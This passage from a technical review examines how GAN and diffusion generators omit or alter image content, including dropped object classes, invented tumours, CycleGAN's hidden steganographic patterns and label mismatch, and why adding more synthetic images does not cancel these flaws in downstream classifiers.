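Large human figures and the parallel lines of fences disappeared from the reconstructed photographs. The generator drew the scenes as if these things had never been there, rather than drawing them badly. If a GAN for street scenes failed in the same way, it would produce convincing streets with no pedestrians, and a reviewer looking at one image at a time would have little reason to object.

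The generator left out people more than fountains, even though people were more common in the real church photographs, so rarity does not fully explain these omissions. Bau and colleagues suggest that a GAN can skip classes that are too hard to draw and still keep its average image quality high, but they do not explain why it skips one class and keeps another. A developer therefore cannot predict the omissions just by counting the training images of each class.

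### Estimating variety from near-duplicates

Arora and Zhang's test measures the variety of a generator's output without needing a list of things to look for. It relies on the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, the number of images one must draw before finding a duplicate indicates how many different images the generator makes.

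The tester draws a batch of generated images, uses software to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checks by eye whether any pair shows essentially the same picture. The tester then repeats this with new batches. If the generator chose with equal probability among $N$ distinct images, the probability of at least one duplicate in a batch of $s$ would be about

$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}$$

This reaches one half when $N \approx 0.72\,s^2$, which Arora and Zhang round up to $s^2$.

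After training on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, an early image GAN called DCGAN produced near-duplicates in at least half of its batches of about 400 faces. This implies that the generator could effectively produce no more than about $400^2 = 160{,}000$ different faces, or 115,000 without the rounding, which is fewer than the number of training photographs. ALI, another type of GAN, needed batches of 1,000 to produce near-duplicates as often, which implies about a million different faces.

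The results were worse for a GAN that made small pictures of ten kinds of object. For cars, batches of 50 were enough to find duplicates, implying about 2,500 different images, fewer than the 6,000 pictures of cars in the dataset. For ships, the batch size was 500, implying about 250,000 different images, so the same generator can have a hundred times more variety in one class than in another. In both experiments, the closest training images differed visibly from the duplicates, so the generators were not simply copying their training sets.

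The calculation assumes independent draws and equal probabilities. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out the second assumption, which real generators are unlikely to meet. If one image had a 10% chance of appearing on each draw, a batch of 20 would probably contain it at least twice, even if the generator could also make billions of others. Arora and Zhang reply that producing a few images far too often is a failure of training. Their estimate is therefore best read as the number of images that make up most of the output, not the number the generator could make.

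The test also depends on people and software recognising near-duplicates. If the software misses some pairs, the images seem more varied than they are. People cannot tell whether two blurry images match, and for a GAN trained on bedrooms, the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted images that shared one noise pattern. Finally, the test only estimates how many different images a generator can produce. A generator with a million different images may still produce no rear views, so a developer also needs a comparison like that of Bau and colleagues to find out what is missing.

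### Training on very small datasets

Those GANs were trained on tens of thousands of images or more. With only a hundred, the discriminator can memorise them instead of learning what real images have in common, so its scores no longer help the generator improve. De Mitri and colleagues report that this usually results in poor images and mode collapse.

Adding rotated, shifted or recoloured copies to a GAN's training set can teach the generator to produce altered images too. Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) and DiffAugment avoid this by altering both real and generated images just before they enter the discriminator. The discriminator then has more to memorise, and the generator can still learn to make unaltered images.

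ADA also adjusts how often it alters images. One of its measures of memorising compares the discriminator's average output on training images ($d_1$), on real images kept out of training ($d_2$) and on generated images ($d_3$):

$$r = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{d_1 - d_3}$$

The value is 0 when the discriminator scores real images it wasn't trained on the same as those it was, and 1 when it scores them the same as generated images, which means it has learned nothing general about real ones. ADA alters images more often as the value rises.

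De Mitri and colleagues tested both methods with StyleGAN2 on faces and on pictures of six kinds of object, such as cars and beds. The table shows the FID scores (lower is better).

| Training images | StyleGAN2 alone | With ADA | With DiffAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 faces | 207.88 | 37.71 | 53.83 |
| 1,127 faces | 183.98 | 16.67 | 42.83 |
| 19,451 faces | 18.43 | 12.24 | 11.44 |
| 120 scenes | 274.14 | 233.99 | 250.88 |
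| 1,200 scenes | 90.56 | 59.79 | 62.86 |
| 14,735 scenes | 21.08 | 16.09 | 16.22 |

ADA greatly improved the FID for 119 faces, but mode collapse was still visible in the images. A developer who looked only at the FID could have missed it. With 120 scenes, the generator produced little more than coloured patches, and neither ADA nor DiffAugment made a noticeable difference. Faces are easier because they all share one layout. On the 119 faces, DiffAugment worsened the FID of another GAN, BigGAN, from 278.97 to 390.61.

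Images generated from such a small set can make a classifier worse. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, Gupta and Brown (2026) cut the training photographs of eight pet breeds to 20 or 50 each, then added 500 generated images per breed. They generated the images with FastGAN, a GAN designed for small datasets, and separately with Stable Diffusion, a pretrained diffusion model they adapted to each breed.

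Average accuracy on the eight breeds was 81.0% without generated images. It fell to 77.8% with FastGAN's images and rose to 82.7% with Stable Diffusion's, although the rise was within the variation between training runs. For breeds with 20 photographs, FastGAN's images formed two or three tight clusters away from the real ones, and these clusters were less pronounced for breeds with 50.

Gupta and Brown blame mode collapse, and the tight clusters support this explanation. However, they measure coverage by the distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, which captures realism, not variety. FastGAN's images were also blurred and had false colours, so the experiment does not show how much of the harm came from omission and how much from poor image quality. It used one dataset and three training runs, and Gupta and Brown treat their suggested threshold of 20 to 50 images as a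 hypothesis. Zhai and colleagues found a gain with eight radar images per class, so the threshold is not a general limit, at least when the classifier uses the generated images only to learn general features.

### Whether newer generators omit less

The best GANs now omit much less than those of 2017, provided they have plenty of training data. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the discriminator's task, which is only to separate real images from generated ones. If a single boundary does that, the generator can satisfy the objective by moving all its images just across the boundary, without spreading them over the real variety. Their model, R3GAN, uses an older idea in which the discriminator compares each generated image with a real one:

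$$\mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is a fixed function that turns the difference between the two scores into a loss. Comparing the scores in effect places a boundary near every real image, so the generator can no longer satisfy the objective by clustering its images in one region.

The test used the benchmark from *PacGAN*, in which each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. With the same small network and stabilising penalties, the classic objective produced 693 combinations and the paired one all 1,000. The full R3GAN also produced all 1,000, compared with 99 for DCGAN and 940 for StyleGAN2. On ordinary photographs at low resolution, R3GAN's recall was 0.59, against 0.48 for the older BigGAN-deep and about 0.63 for many diffusion models.

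These results come from large datasets, and the benchmark has no rare combinations to omit. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training. Recall scores can also be too high. *CADMA* (2026) took artificial data with seven modes and gradually moved the generated samples from six modes into the seventh. Several recall-type scores stayed high even after most samples had moved.

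Diffusion models have an advantage in training because they learn to remove noise from each real image, so even an unusual image contributes directly to the loss. They still omit a lot. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) matched each generated image to the most similar training image and counted how many training images were matched at least once. They used the number of repeats to estimate how many would ever be matched, then divided that by the same estimate for real images.

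None of the models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, scored above 77%. The smallest version of the best model family scored 46%, although its FID was only about 0.9 points worse than the 77% version's. A diffusion model for heart ultrasound scored 14%, and the researchers warn that such gaps are hard to detect by eye. The percentages are better for comparing models than as literal shares of the data, since one model the researchers designed for variety scored 151% on faces.

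Diffusion models sometimes leave out particular objects. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the captions of real images to four older text-to-image models and compared the results with the originals. Bird feeders, DVD discs and blank space on documents were far too rare in the generated images, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were too common.

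A setting that most users of diffusion models turn up also reduces variety. In classifier-free guidance, the software computes each step of image generation twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$v_\gamma = \gamma\, v(x \mid c) + (1-\gamma)\, v(x)$$

Here $v(x \mid c)$ is the step the network proposes for image $x$ given prompt $c$, and $v(x)$ is the step it proposes without a prompt. Values of $\gamma$ above 1 make images clearer and closer to the prompt. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model that these values also pull the images towards a single prototype.

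They then tested a version of FLUX on prompts whose images split about evenly between two outcomes at $\gamma = 1$, such as a subject facing left or right. As $\gamma$ rose, more images matched the prototype, but the other outcome never disappeared. This may help explain why the military vehicles that Fokkinga and colleagues generated with FLUX so often faced the camera, even when prompted for another view. Developers can lower $\gamma$ to recover some variety, but the images become less realistic.

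## Alteration: features invented or removed, and labels that no longer fit

An alteration is an error within a single image, unlike an omission, which is a gap in a whole set of images. The generator adds, removes or changes a feature, so the image no longer shows what it should. Researchers usually call this hallucination. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) uses that word only for errors plausible enough to pass as real. In its example, from the US Food and Drug Administration, an AI model sharpened a CT scan and added two loops of bowel that the patient did not have. The error became evident only when the sharpened scan was compared with the original.

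An alteration does the most harm to training data when it affects what the label describes. Let $h(x)$ be the class of whatever image $x$ really shows, and let $T$ be a translator. The translated image $T(x)$ keeps the label $h(x)$, so the label is wrong whenever

$$h(T(x)) \neq h(x)$$

Label mismatch occurs when an image translator changes an image so that its original label no longer fits. If the translator removes a fuel drum from a tank, the label "tank" still fits, but if it turns the tank into a truck, the label is wrong. A detector's labels also include bounding boxes, so shifting a small vehicle by a few pixels can be enough to make its box wrong.

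*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) shows how removing a feature from an image can make its label wrong. A CycleGAN translated a brain scan with a tumour from FLAIR to T1, both types of MRI image, and removed the tumour. A developer who carried the label over would have an image of a healthy brain labelled "tumour". A second CycleGAN made the opposite error and added a tumour to a healthy brain.

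### Tumours that follow the target set

Cohen and colleagues produced those two examples on purpose, by giving one CycleGAN only healthy T1 scans to imitate and the other only scans with tumours. They then tested less extreme mixtures. They had 1,700 FLAIR slices, half of them with tumours, and the matching T1 image for each. They used 1,400 for training and kept 300 unseen, of which 53% had tumours. They compared three ways of training a translator:

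- **CycleGAN** learned from unpaired images. Half the FLAIR scans always had tumours, while the share in the T1 set varied.
- **A conditional GAN** learned from matched pairs. Its discriminator saw the FLAIR scan next to the real or translated T1 scan.
- **The L1 loss** also used pairs but no discriminator. It penalised the absolute difference, pixel by pixel, between the translation and the patient's real T1 scan.

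The study trained 11 models for each method, with tumour shares in the training data ranging from 0% to 100%. A small classifier with about 80% accuracy diagnosed the translated scans in place of a doctor.

With CycleGAN, the share of the 300 test patients diagnosed with tumours rose as tumours became more common in the T1 set. An unbiased translator would have kept that share constant across the 11 models, because the test patients were the same throughout. The conditional GAN's diagnoses were steadier, but its pixel errors changed with the mixture. L1 was the most consistent and failed clearly only when its training set contained no tumours.

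The classifier's errors make the individual percentages unreliable, but they don't explain a trend that follows the training mixture. The comparison between methods is less reliable than that trend. Only CycleGAN trained on two sets with different tumour shares, because the other methods used paired images, which have the same share on both sides. Its poor result therefore reflects its data as well as its loss function. Still, the unmatched archives that developers give to CycleGAN may well differ in this way.

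Cohen and colleagues warned against letting doctors diagnose from translated scans. They did not train a downstream model on these scans, but they say they do not want to discourage others from doing so.

### Why the loss changes the patient

A little arithmetic shows why matching a distribution can require wrong labels. Suppose a share $s$ of the source scans have tumours, and a share $q$ of the target scans do. A translator that matches the target set perfectly must produce tumours in a share $q$ of its images. The share of scans whose class changes is therefore at least

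$$|s - q|$$

If half the source scans and 20% of the target scans have tumours, a translator that matches the target perfectly must change the class of at least 30% of the source scans, or three in every five of those with a tumour. The adversarial loss pushes towards this result, but real translators do not match the target perfectly, so the actual share may differ. If tumours are equally common in the source and target, the minimum is zero, although the translator could still remove tumours from some scans and add them to others.

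The L1 loss applies no such pressure, because it compares each translation with the same patient's real scan. Adding a tumour to a healthy brain therefore increases the error, however common tumours are in the training set. L1 also works locally, so even a model trained only on scans with tumours could translate healthy brains, because every training scan included some healthy tissue. A model trained without tumours had no examples of how one should look in T1, and no choice of loss could supply that information.

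### Information hidden in faint patterns

The cycle-consistency loss may not protect the tumour. A translator that erases the tumour should be unable to restore it when translating the image back, but Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that CycleGAN can restore details that aren't visible in the translated image. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. In one case, the generated map showed a white roof with black dots as plain grey, yet the return translation restored the dots perfectly.

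The map contained a faint, fine-grained pattern, which became visible when Chu and colleagues increased the contrast. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as possible. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. The researchers could make the return translator produce an aerial photograph of their choice by adding a faint pattern to virtually any map.

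Maps contain less detail than photographs, so many different photographs fit the same map. A generator can satisfy both losses by hiding the extra detail in the map, which still looks real and lets the photograph be recovered intact. Cohen and colleagues raise the possibility that a tumour could be hidden the same way when the target set has none. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that the visible image kept its content. The hidden detail may also leave a pattern that a downstream model can learn from.

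Adding noise, blur or compression before an image is translated back can destroy the hidden pattern. This makes the reconstruction error more meaningful, but the discriminator still rewards images that match the target set. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the hidden information. When the model translates a target image back to the source style, a small network picks out features with no counterpart in that style, such as tumours. The model passes these features separately to the translator that restores the image, so that translator should be less likely to invent them.

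The StegoGAN test used a healthy source set and a target set in which 60% of scans had tumours. All 335 test brains were healthy, so every tumour in a translated image was false. A separate tumour detector marked 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels as tumour in CycleGAN's images and 1.1 in StegoGAN's. Another GAN, SRUNIT, had 15.1 false tumour pixels per 10,000, even though its FID was almost the same as StegoGAN's (58.9 against 58.5).

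Similarly, with aerial photographs, every method except StegoGAN drew more highways where there were none as Wu and colleagues put more maps with highways in the target set. StegoGAN needs careful tuning, though, because one of its settings makes the images look better but adds more false features. Tuning it by eye could therefore make the data worse.

### From a camera or simulator to another sensor

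The danger should be greater when the two images come from different kinds of sensor. An infrared camera records heat, but a colour photograph does not show whether an engine is warm, as Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) point out in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. A translation model can only draw heat patterns it learned from other vehicles. Granstedt and colleagues conclude that hallucinations must be expected when the physics of the two images differs greatly, and advise against such uses.

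The translator fills in missing information differently depending on its loss. Under an L1 loss, the best guess for a pixel is the median of the values that fit the input. If most similar vehicles in the training set had cold engines, the translator would draw every engine cold. An adversarial loss would favour a realistic mixture of hot and cold engines, but the photograph would not show which vehicles should have hot ones. Each image could look convincing under either loss.

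A simulated vehicle translated into infrared or radar may therefore look right but lack the signature that identifies it, or even acquire another vehicle's signature. This is an inference. Eker and colleagues trained detectors for a single class, "vehicle", so their experiment could not show one type being mistaken for another. The risk should be smaller when a GAN refines a radar simulator's output, because the simulator has already computed the echoes from the vehicle's shape. The refiner could still weaken or move those echoes.

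Related radar studies make the inference more credible. *GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026) warns that without explicit constraints in the model, generated radar images may break the physics of radar, which can affect target recognition. *X-Fake* (2024) presents a method that finds and corrects unrealistic details in simulated and generated radar images. A classifier trained on the corrected images outperformed classifiers trained on the original simulated data by 30%. Plausible-looking details can evidently matter a lot to a classifier, although this result doesn't isolate errors introduced by translation.

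### Masks and losses that protect a feature

Granstedt and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce hallucinations and found none that prevents them. Some do reduce the harm. A developer who has outlined the important object can use the outline, or mask, to correct it after translation. Sallé, Andrade-Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self-training*, did this for a benign tumour of a nerve near the ear. They used CycleGAN to translate scans with outlined tumours into another type of MRI image, then trained a model to outline tumours in real scans of that type. They measured the overlap between the model's outline $A$ and the correct one $B$ with the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match:

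$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

CycleGAN altered the tumours and weakened their contrast, and the damage varied from one training run to the next. When Sallé and colleagues trained it three times with identical settings on scans from two hospitals, the downstream Dice scores were 0.243, 0.743 and 0.474. Training it on scans from only one hospital gave steadier scores, between 0.668 and 0.711.

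They then used the masks to brighten or darken each chosen tumour by several amounts, and blended the result into the scan with a small GAN. In their main comparison, this raised the Dice score from 0.774 to 0.847. Changing the brightness without the GAN gave 0.839, so most of the gain came from the mask. The score rose from 0.786 to 0.893 for the 15 largest tumours, but only from 0.763 to 0.781 for the 15 smallest. The method also relies on the translator leaving the tumour in place, because brightening the outlined area cannot bring back a tumour that has disappeared.

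A feature-preserving loss acts earlier, by penalising the translator during training. *Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) uses one when translating daytime driving scenes into night scenes. A discriminator that judges overall style rewards coloured lights because they are typical of night, so translators add tail-lights and traffic signals to the background. These invented objects have no bounding boxes, so a detector trained on the images learns to treat things that look like traffic lights as background.

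Li and colleagues also trained their discriminator to mark every pixel that resembles a labelled type of object. One loss penalises such pixels outside the labelled boxes. Another pushes those pixels' features away from the average features of real objects of that type. The table shows average precision on real night images for detectors trained on real day images plus each kind of translated image. The scores are averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, a stricter measure than mAP50.

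| Training images | All classes | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Real day only | 13.75 | 8.28 |
| Day and CycleGAN night | 13.16 | 4.60 |
| Day and Cycle-Diffusion night | 13.62 | 4.91 |
| Day and InstructPix2Pix night | 10.84 | 3.45 |
| Day and new method, without the two losses | 14.11 | 5.48 |
| Day and new method, with both losses | 17.40 | 8.55 |
| Real night only | 17.86 | 11.93 |

CycleGAN's images nearly halved the score for traffic lights. All ten earlier translators left the traffic-light score below the day-only score, including several that improved the average over all classes, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the damage. The two new losses raised the traffic-light score to slightly above the day-only score, but it was still well below the score with real night images. These losses require labelled boxes in the night images and protect only the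 labelled types of object.

For radar, the feature to protect is the arrangement of bright echoes. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Φ-GAN*, describe a vehicle as $N$ reflecting points, whose combined echo is

$$E(f,\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \exp\!\left(-j\,\frac{4\pi f}{c}\,(x_i\cos\phi + y_i\sin\phi)\right)$$

Here $A_i$ is the strength of point $i$, $x_i$ and $y_i$ give its position, $f$ is the radar frequency, $\phi$ is the viewing angle, $c$ is the speed of light and $j$ is the imaginary unit. A small module estimates the strengths and positions from each image. Training penalizes the generator when the estimates for its images differ from those for real images of the same vehicle at the same angle, and a second discriminator evaluates images rebuilt from the points alone. Zhang and colleagues report better results than other methods on three radar datasets with few training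 images. But their GAN generates images from labels rather than translating existing ones, and the penalty needs real images, which don't exist for angles that nobody has measured.

### Paired data and diffusion models

Eker and colleagues tested how much paired images help in infrared. They trained several translators on matched colour and infrared images from three collections of drone footage, then applied them to colour images from two other collections, Kust4K and VTUAV. The translated images kept the vehicle boxes from the colour originals. The table shows detection scores on real infrared images, averaged over the same overlap thresholds as in the driving experiment.

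| Added to the original infrared training images | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour images, unchanged | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| Colour images in greyscale | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| GAN translation (pix2pixHD) | 56.3 | 32.0 |
| Diffusion editor (FLUX-LoRA) | 46.3 | 21.1 |
| Diffusion with ControlNet | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Greyscale and ControlNet images | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Real infrared from the same collection | 67.5 | 52.3 |

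The GAN's images helped the detector, but less than converting the photographs to greyscale, which cannot move a vehicle or add a hot engine. Much of the benefit evidently came from showing the detector the new scenes. Training the GAN on pairs also did not supply the heat information that the photographs lack. Eker and colleagues suggest that the GAN did poorly because it learned only one infrared version of each photograph, when several were possible.

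The two diffusion methods in the table differ in how well they preserve the original layout. ControlNet, an added network that uses the colour image to guide the structure of the output, kept the vehicles in place. The editor, which received the colour image with an instruction to convert it to infrared, sometimes moved the vehicles out of their boxes. Adding the editor's images lowered the score by 4.5 points on both collections. Label mismatch is the likely cause, but Eker and colleagues identified the shifted vehicles by looking at the images and did not test that explanation by retraining with corrected boxes.

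Other recent studies find alterations in diffusion output. *OSCAR* (2026) reports that some diffusion models for turning radar into ordinary satellite images produce sharper textures but perform poorly when the radar image is ambiguous. In *ProSR* (2026), which concerns sharpening radar images, GANs often added gritty artefacts and standard diffusion models smoothed textures too much. Both kinds of model tended to invent structures. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (Liu, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) traces one source of error to translators that first convert the input image back into noise. The conversion is imperfect, so the new image is often less faithful to the original.

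Small training sets make this worse. *Unified MRI Brain Image Translation via Hierarchical Tumor Structure Comparison* (2026) reports that the quality of diffusion-based MRI translation tends to fall when data are scarce.

The most favourable result comes from *VS-DDPM* (2026), in which a diffusion model filled in a missing type of MRI scan. A model that outlines tumours lost only 4.5% of its Dice score when it used the generated scan in place of the real one. But the generated scans had faint background noise that worsened the tumour model's results until the researchers removed the noise.

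## How a trained model takes over the flaws, and why volume does not cancel them

Omissions and alterations matter only if they carry over into the downstream model. The argument that they do, and that generating more images is no cure, has three premises:

1. The generator's images have a different distribution from real ones.
2. The downstream model fits the images it trains on, including whatever is wrong with them.
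3. Generating more images reduces random error but leaves the difference between the two distributions as it was.

The evidence supports all three. However, the difference often does less harm than the argument implies, and more images help up to a point.

### How different generated images are

One measure of the difference is the total variation distance. Let $P$ be the distribution of real labelled images and $Q$ the distribution of generated ones. The distance is

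$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

where $A$ can be any set of labelled images, and "sup" takes the largest gap over all such sets. If 5% of real images show a tank from behind and no generated image does, the distance is at least 0.05. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Wrong labels count too, because $P$ and $Q$ describe images together with their labels.

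The total variation distance (TV) also limits how accurately any classifier can tell real images from generated ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, so if a network reaches 99% accuracy, the distance is about 0.98 or more.

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, ran this test on four recent text-to-image models, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. They had another model describe 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears, then used the descriptions as prompts. A network separated the real photographs from the generated images almost perfectly, even though many of the generated images looked photographic. A GAN should leave gaps too. It produces each image from a fairly short list of random numbers, much shorter than the list of pixels, so its images probably cover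 only a small part of the space that real images occupy.

### What the difference can do to the error

Suppose a share $a$ of the training data is generated, so the model learns from the mixture $M = (1-a)P + aQ$. Give each prediction a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk $R(h)$ of a classifier $h$ is its average loss on new images from a distribution. The risk on the mixture is a weighted average of the risks on real and generated images, so

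$$R_M(h) - R_P(h) = a\,\big[R_Q(h) - R_P(h)\big]$$

With losses between 0 and 1, the two risks in the bracket cannot differ by more than the total variation distance. Therefore

$$|R_P(h) - R_M(h)| \le a\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The number of images does not appear in this bound. Generating more images leaves the distance unchanged and raises $a$, which weakens the guarantee.

The bound is often very loose. With equal amounts of real and generated data and a distance of 0.98, it allows a classifier with a 2% error on the mixture to have a 51% error on real images. But real images make up half of the mixture, so a 51% error on them would mean an error of at least 25.5% on the mixture. The error on real images can be at most $1/(1-a)$ times the error on the mixture, where $a$ is the generated share, so here it can be at most 4%. This limit stops being useful as generated images come to dominate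 the mixture, because at $a = 0.99$ the factor is 100.

The total variation distance also counts differences that don't affect the task. A faint pixel pattern in every generated image would push it close to 1, even if no classifier used the pattern. In a toy experiment with points on a plane, Odunlami and colleagues moved the artificial training points away from the real ones. Moving them along the boundary between the two classes did fairly little harm on average, even once the artificial and real points no longer overlapped. Moving them across the boundary removed one class from the training data, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

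They showed that the worst case can happen with images by training a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. It misclassified at most 0.5% of the generated images but 99.25% of the real ones. A developer would not train a classifier this way by accident. When they trained 90 ordinary networks on generated images alone, the networks that did better on generated images usually did better on real ones too. For one generator, the error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on real images. A developer could use a test on generated images to rank classifiers, but not to find out how often the best one will fail in the field.

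### Training on generated images alone

Ordinary training does not distinguish correct images from incorrect ones. Li and colleagues found that when image translators added traffic lights without bounding boxes to night scenes, detectors trained on the results became worse at finding real traffic lights. A developer can measure how much of a generator's error carries over by training a classifier only on generated images and testing it on real ones. Ravuri and Vinyals named the resulting accuracy the classification accuracy score (*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, 2019).

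In one study, researchers replaced all of the roughly 1.3 million training images in ImageNet with images of the same classes from BigGAN-deep, then one of the best GANs. A ResNet-50 trained on the real images named the right class first for 73.09% of real test images (top-1 accuracy) and had it among its five best guesses for 91.47% (top-5). One trained on the generated images scored 42.65% and 65.92%, relative losses of 41.6% and 27.9%. The paper's abstract swaps these two percentage losses, as its results table shows.

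Almost every class did worse, and accuracy for balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas fell to zero. Lack of variety was probably a large part of the problem. BigGAN-deep's truncation setting redraws extreme random inputs, which makes the images look better but also more alike. At the strictest setting, top-1 accuracy was 5.11%, even though the number of training images was the same. VQ-VAE-2, which is not a GAN, reached 54.83% despite an FID more than three times as high as BigGAN-deep's.

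Better sampling can recover part of the loss. In *This Dataset Does Not Exist*, Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019) trained a smaller classifier on BigGAN images of ten ImageNet classes, using 13,000 images in each pass. They tried three improvements. The first replaced half the images with new ones after every pass. The second adjusted the generator's random numbers to produce images that were hard for the current classifier. The third used unlabelled real images to update the averages that the trained network uses to rescale its internal values.

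| Training images and method | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| Generated, fixed random set | 70.6% |
| Generated, half replaced after each pass | 78.6% |
| Generated, half replaced, with hard images | 81.8% |
| Generated, all three improvements | 85.6% |
| Generated, replacement and adaptation, ten times the training | 88.8% |
| Real | 88.4% |

The last two rows differ by only 0.4 points, or two of the 500 test images, but the comparison gave the generated images an advantage. The classifier trained on real images had only a tenth as many passes as the one trained on generated images, and the GAN had learned from all of ImageNet, about a hundred times as many real images as the real-image classifier saw. Still, most of the original shortfall came from how the developers sampled and used the generator, which they could change without retraining it.

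Newer generators do not automatically make better training data. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested thirteen open text-to-image models on 200 ImageNet classes, with 500 images per class. Training on real images gave 73.0% accuracy. When the prompt was only the class name, classifiers trained on images from newer models generally did worse on real photographs than those trained on older models' images, even though the newer models followed prompts better. A classifier trained on real images recognised the generated ones fairly well, so most of them evidently showed the right object. But the generated images covered too little of the real variety, and their fine texture was wrong. More detailed prompts, based on real images, improved the variety but barely helped the texture.

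Part of the texture problem comes from the network that many diffusion models use to compress images. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed the real photographs through such a network before training, accuracy fell from 73.0% to about 70%, and the accuracy of a classifier that saw only fine detail fell from 51.6% to about 37%.

A generator adapted to the task can do far better. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, retrained Google's Imagen model on ImageNet and chose sampling settings that suited a classifier. On the test that Ravuri and Vinyals used, a classifier trained on its images reached a top-1 accuracy of 69.24%, less than four points below one trained on real data. The adaptation took more than a million labelled photographs, so the result is little evidence of what a developer could achieve with eight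 photographs of a howitzer.

### How far more images help

Replacing half the images after each pass meant that the classifier saw nearly a million different images over the 150 passes instead of 13,000, and its accuracy rose by eight points. More generated images can evidently remove a lot of random error.

In other cases, adding more generated data changes almost nothing. In *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017) trained five early kinds of GAN on photographs of celebrities, with separate generators for smiling and unsmiling faces. A simple classifier trained to tell smiling from unsmiling faces reached 85.6% accuracy when it learned from real images, and between 69.5% and 83.4% when it learned from generated ones. Using ten times as many generated images raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for one GAN and changed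 it by no more than 0.1 points for the other four.

A deep network did even worse on the generated faces. Trained on 156,160 images from any one of the five GANs, it scored at most 65.3%, compared with 71.2% when trained on about 150 real photographs. A classifier trained on real faces agreed with at least 93% of the labels on the generated ones, so wrong labels do not explain the gap. These GANs are old and the images were small, so the gap would probably be a different size today.

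A formula from Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, shows how volume can help at first and then stop helping. It concerns a much simpler task than image recognition, namely estimating an average from $n$ real measurements pooled with $m$ from another source. The expected squared error is

$$\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2 \Delta^2 + \frac{d}{n+m}$$

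Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the true averages of the two sources, and $d$ is the number of quantities in the average, each with a variance of 1. As $m$ grows, the first term, which comes from the difference between the sources, grows towards $\Delta^2$, and the second term, which is random error, shrinks towards zero. With unlimited artificial data, the estimate is only as good as one that ignores the real measurements.

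The worked example uses 100 real measurements of one quantity and $\Delta^2 = 0.02$. The last column uses a second formula from the same work, which applies when the analyst gives each source its ideal weight instead of counting every measurement equally.

| Artificial measurements added | Error when pooled equally | Error with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 25 | 0.0088 | 0.0086 |
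| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 |
| 900 | 0.0172 | 0.0068 |
| Unlimited | 0.0200 | 0.0067 |

Adding a few artificial measurements improves the estimate, adding 100 cancels the benefit, and adding 900 makes the estimate much worse than using the real data alone. With ideal weights, adding more artificial data never hurts, but the gains soon level off.

Image classifiers can follow the same pattern. Azizi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million real images plus synthetic ones from Imagen. Adding 1.2 million synthetic images raised accuracy from 76.39% to 78.12%, but with 4.8 million it was back at 76.34%, and with 10.8 million it fell to 73.70%. The turning point depends on the task. With images of 64 by 64 pixels, accuracy was still rising at 10.8 million. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, 2025) derives a best ratio of synthetic to real data from the distance between their distributions,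 and predicts that test error will rise on either side of it.

GAN images have reached that turning point much earlier on ImageNet. When Ravuri and Vinyals added BigGAN-deep images to the full real set, top-5 accuracy rose by about 0.2% at best, and most settings made the classifier worse. The gain came from strict truncation, the same setting that did so badly when generated images replaced the real ones. Image quality apparently mattered more when the real photographs supplied variety.

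### A rare condition among 50,500 images

An average over all images can hide what happens to a rare condition. Suppose a developer has 500 real photographs of vehicles, 25 of which (5%) show a vehicle under camouflage netting. The generator omits netting, much as the church generator that Bau and colleagues studied omitted people. The developer adds 50,000 generated images, and the share of training images with netting becomes

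$$\frac{25}{500 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.05\%$$

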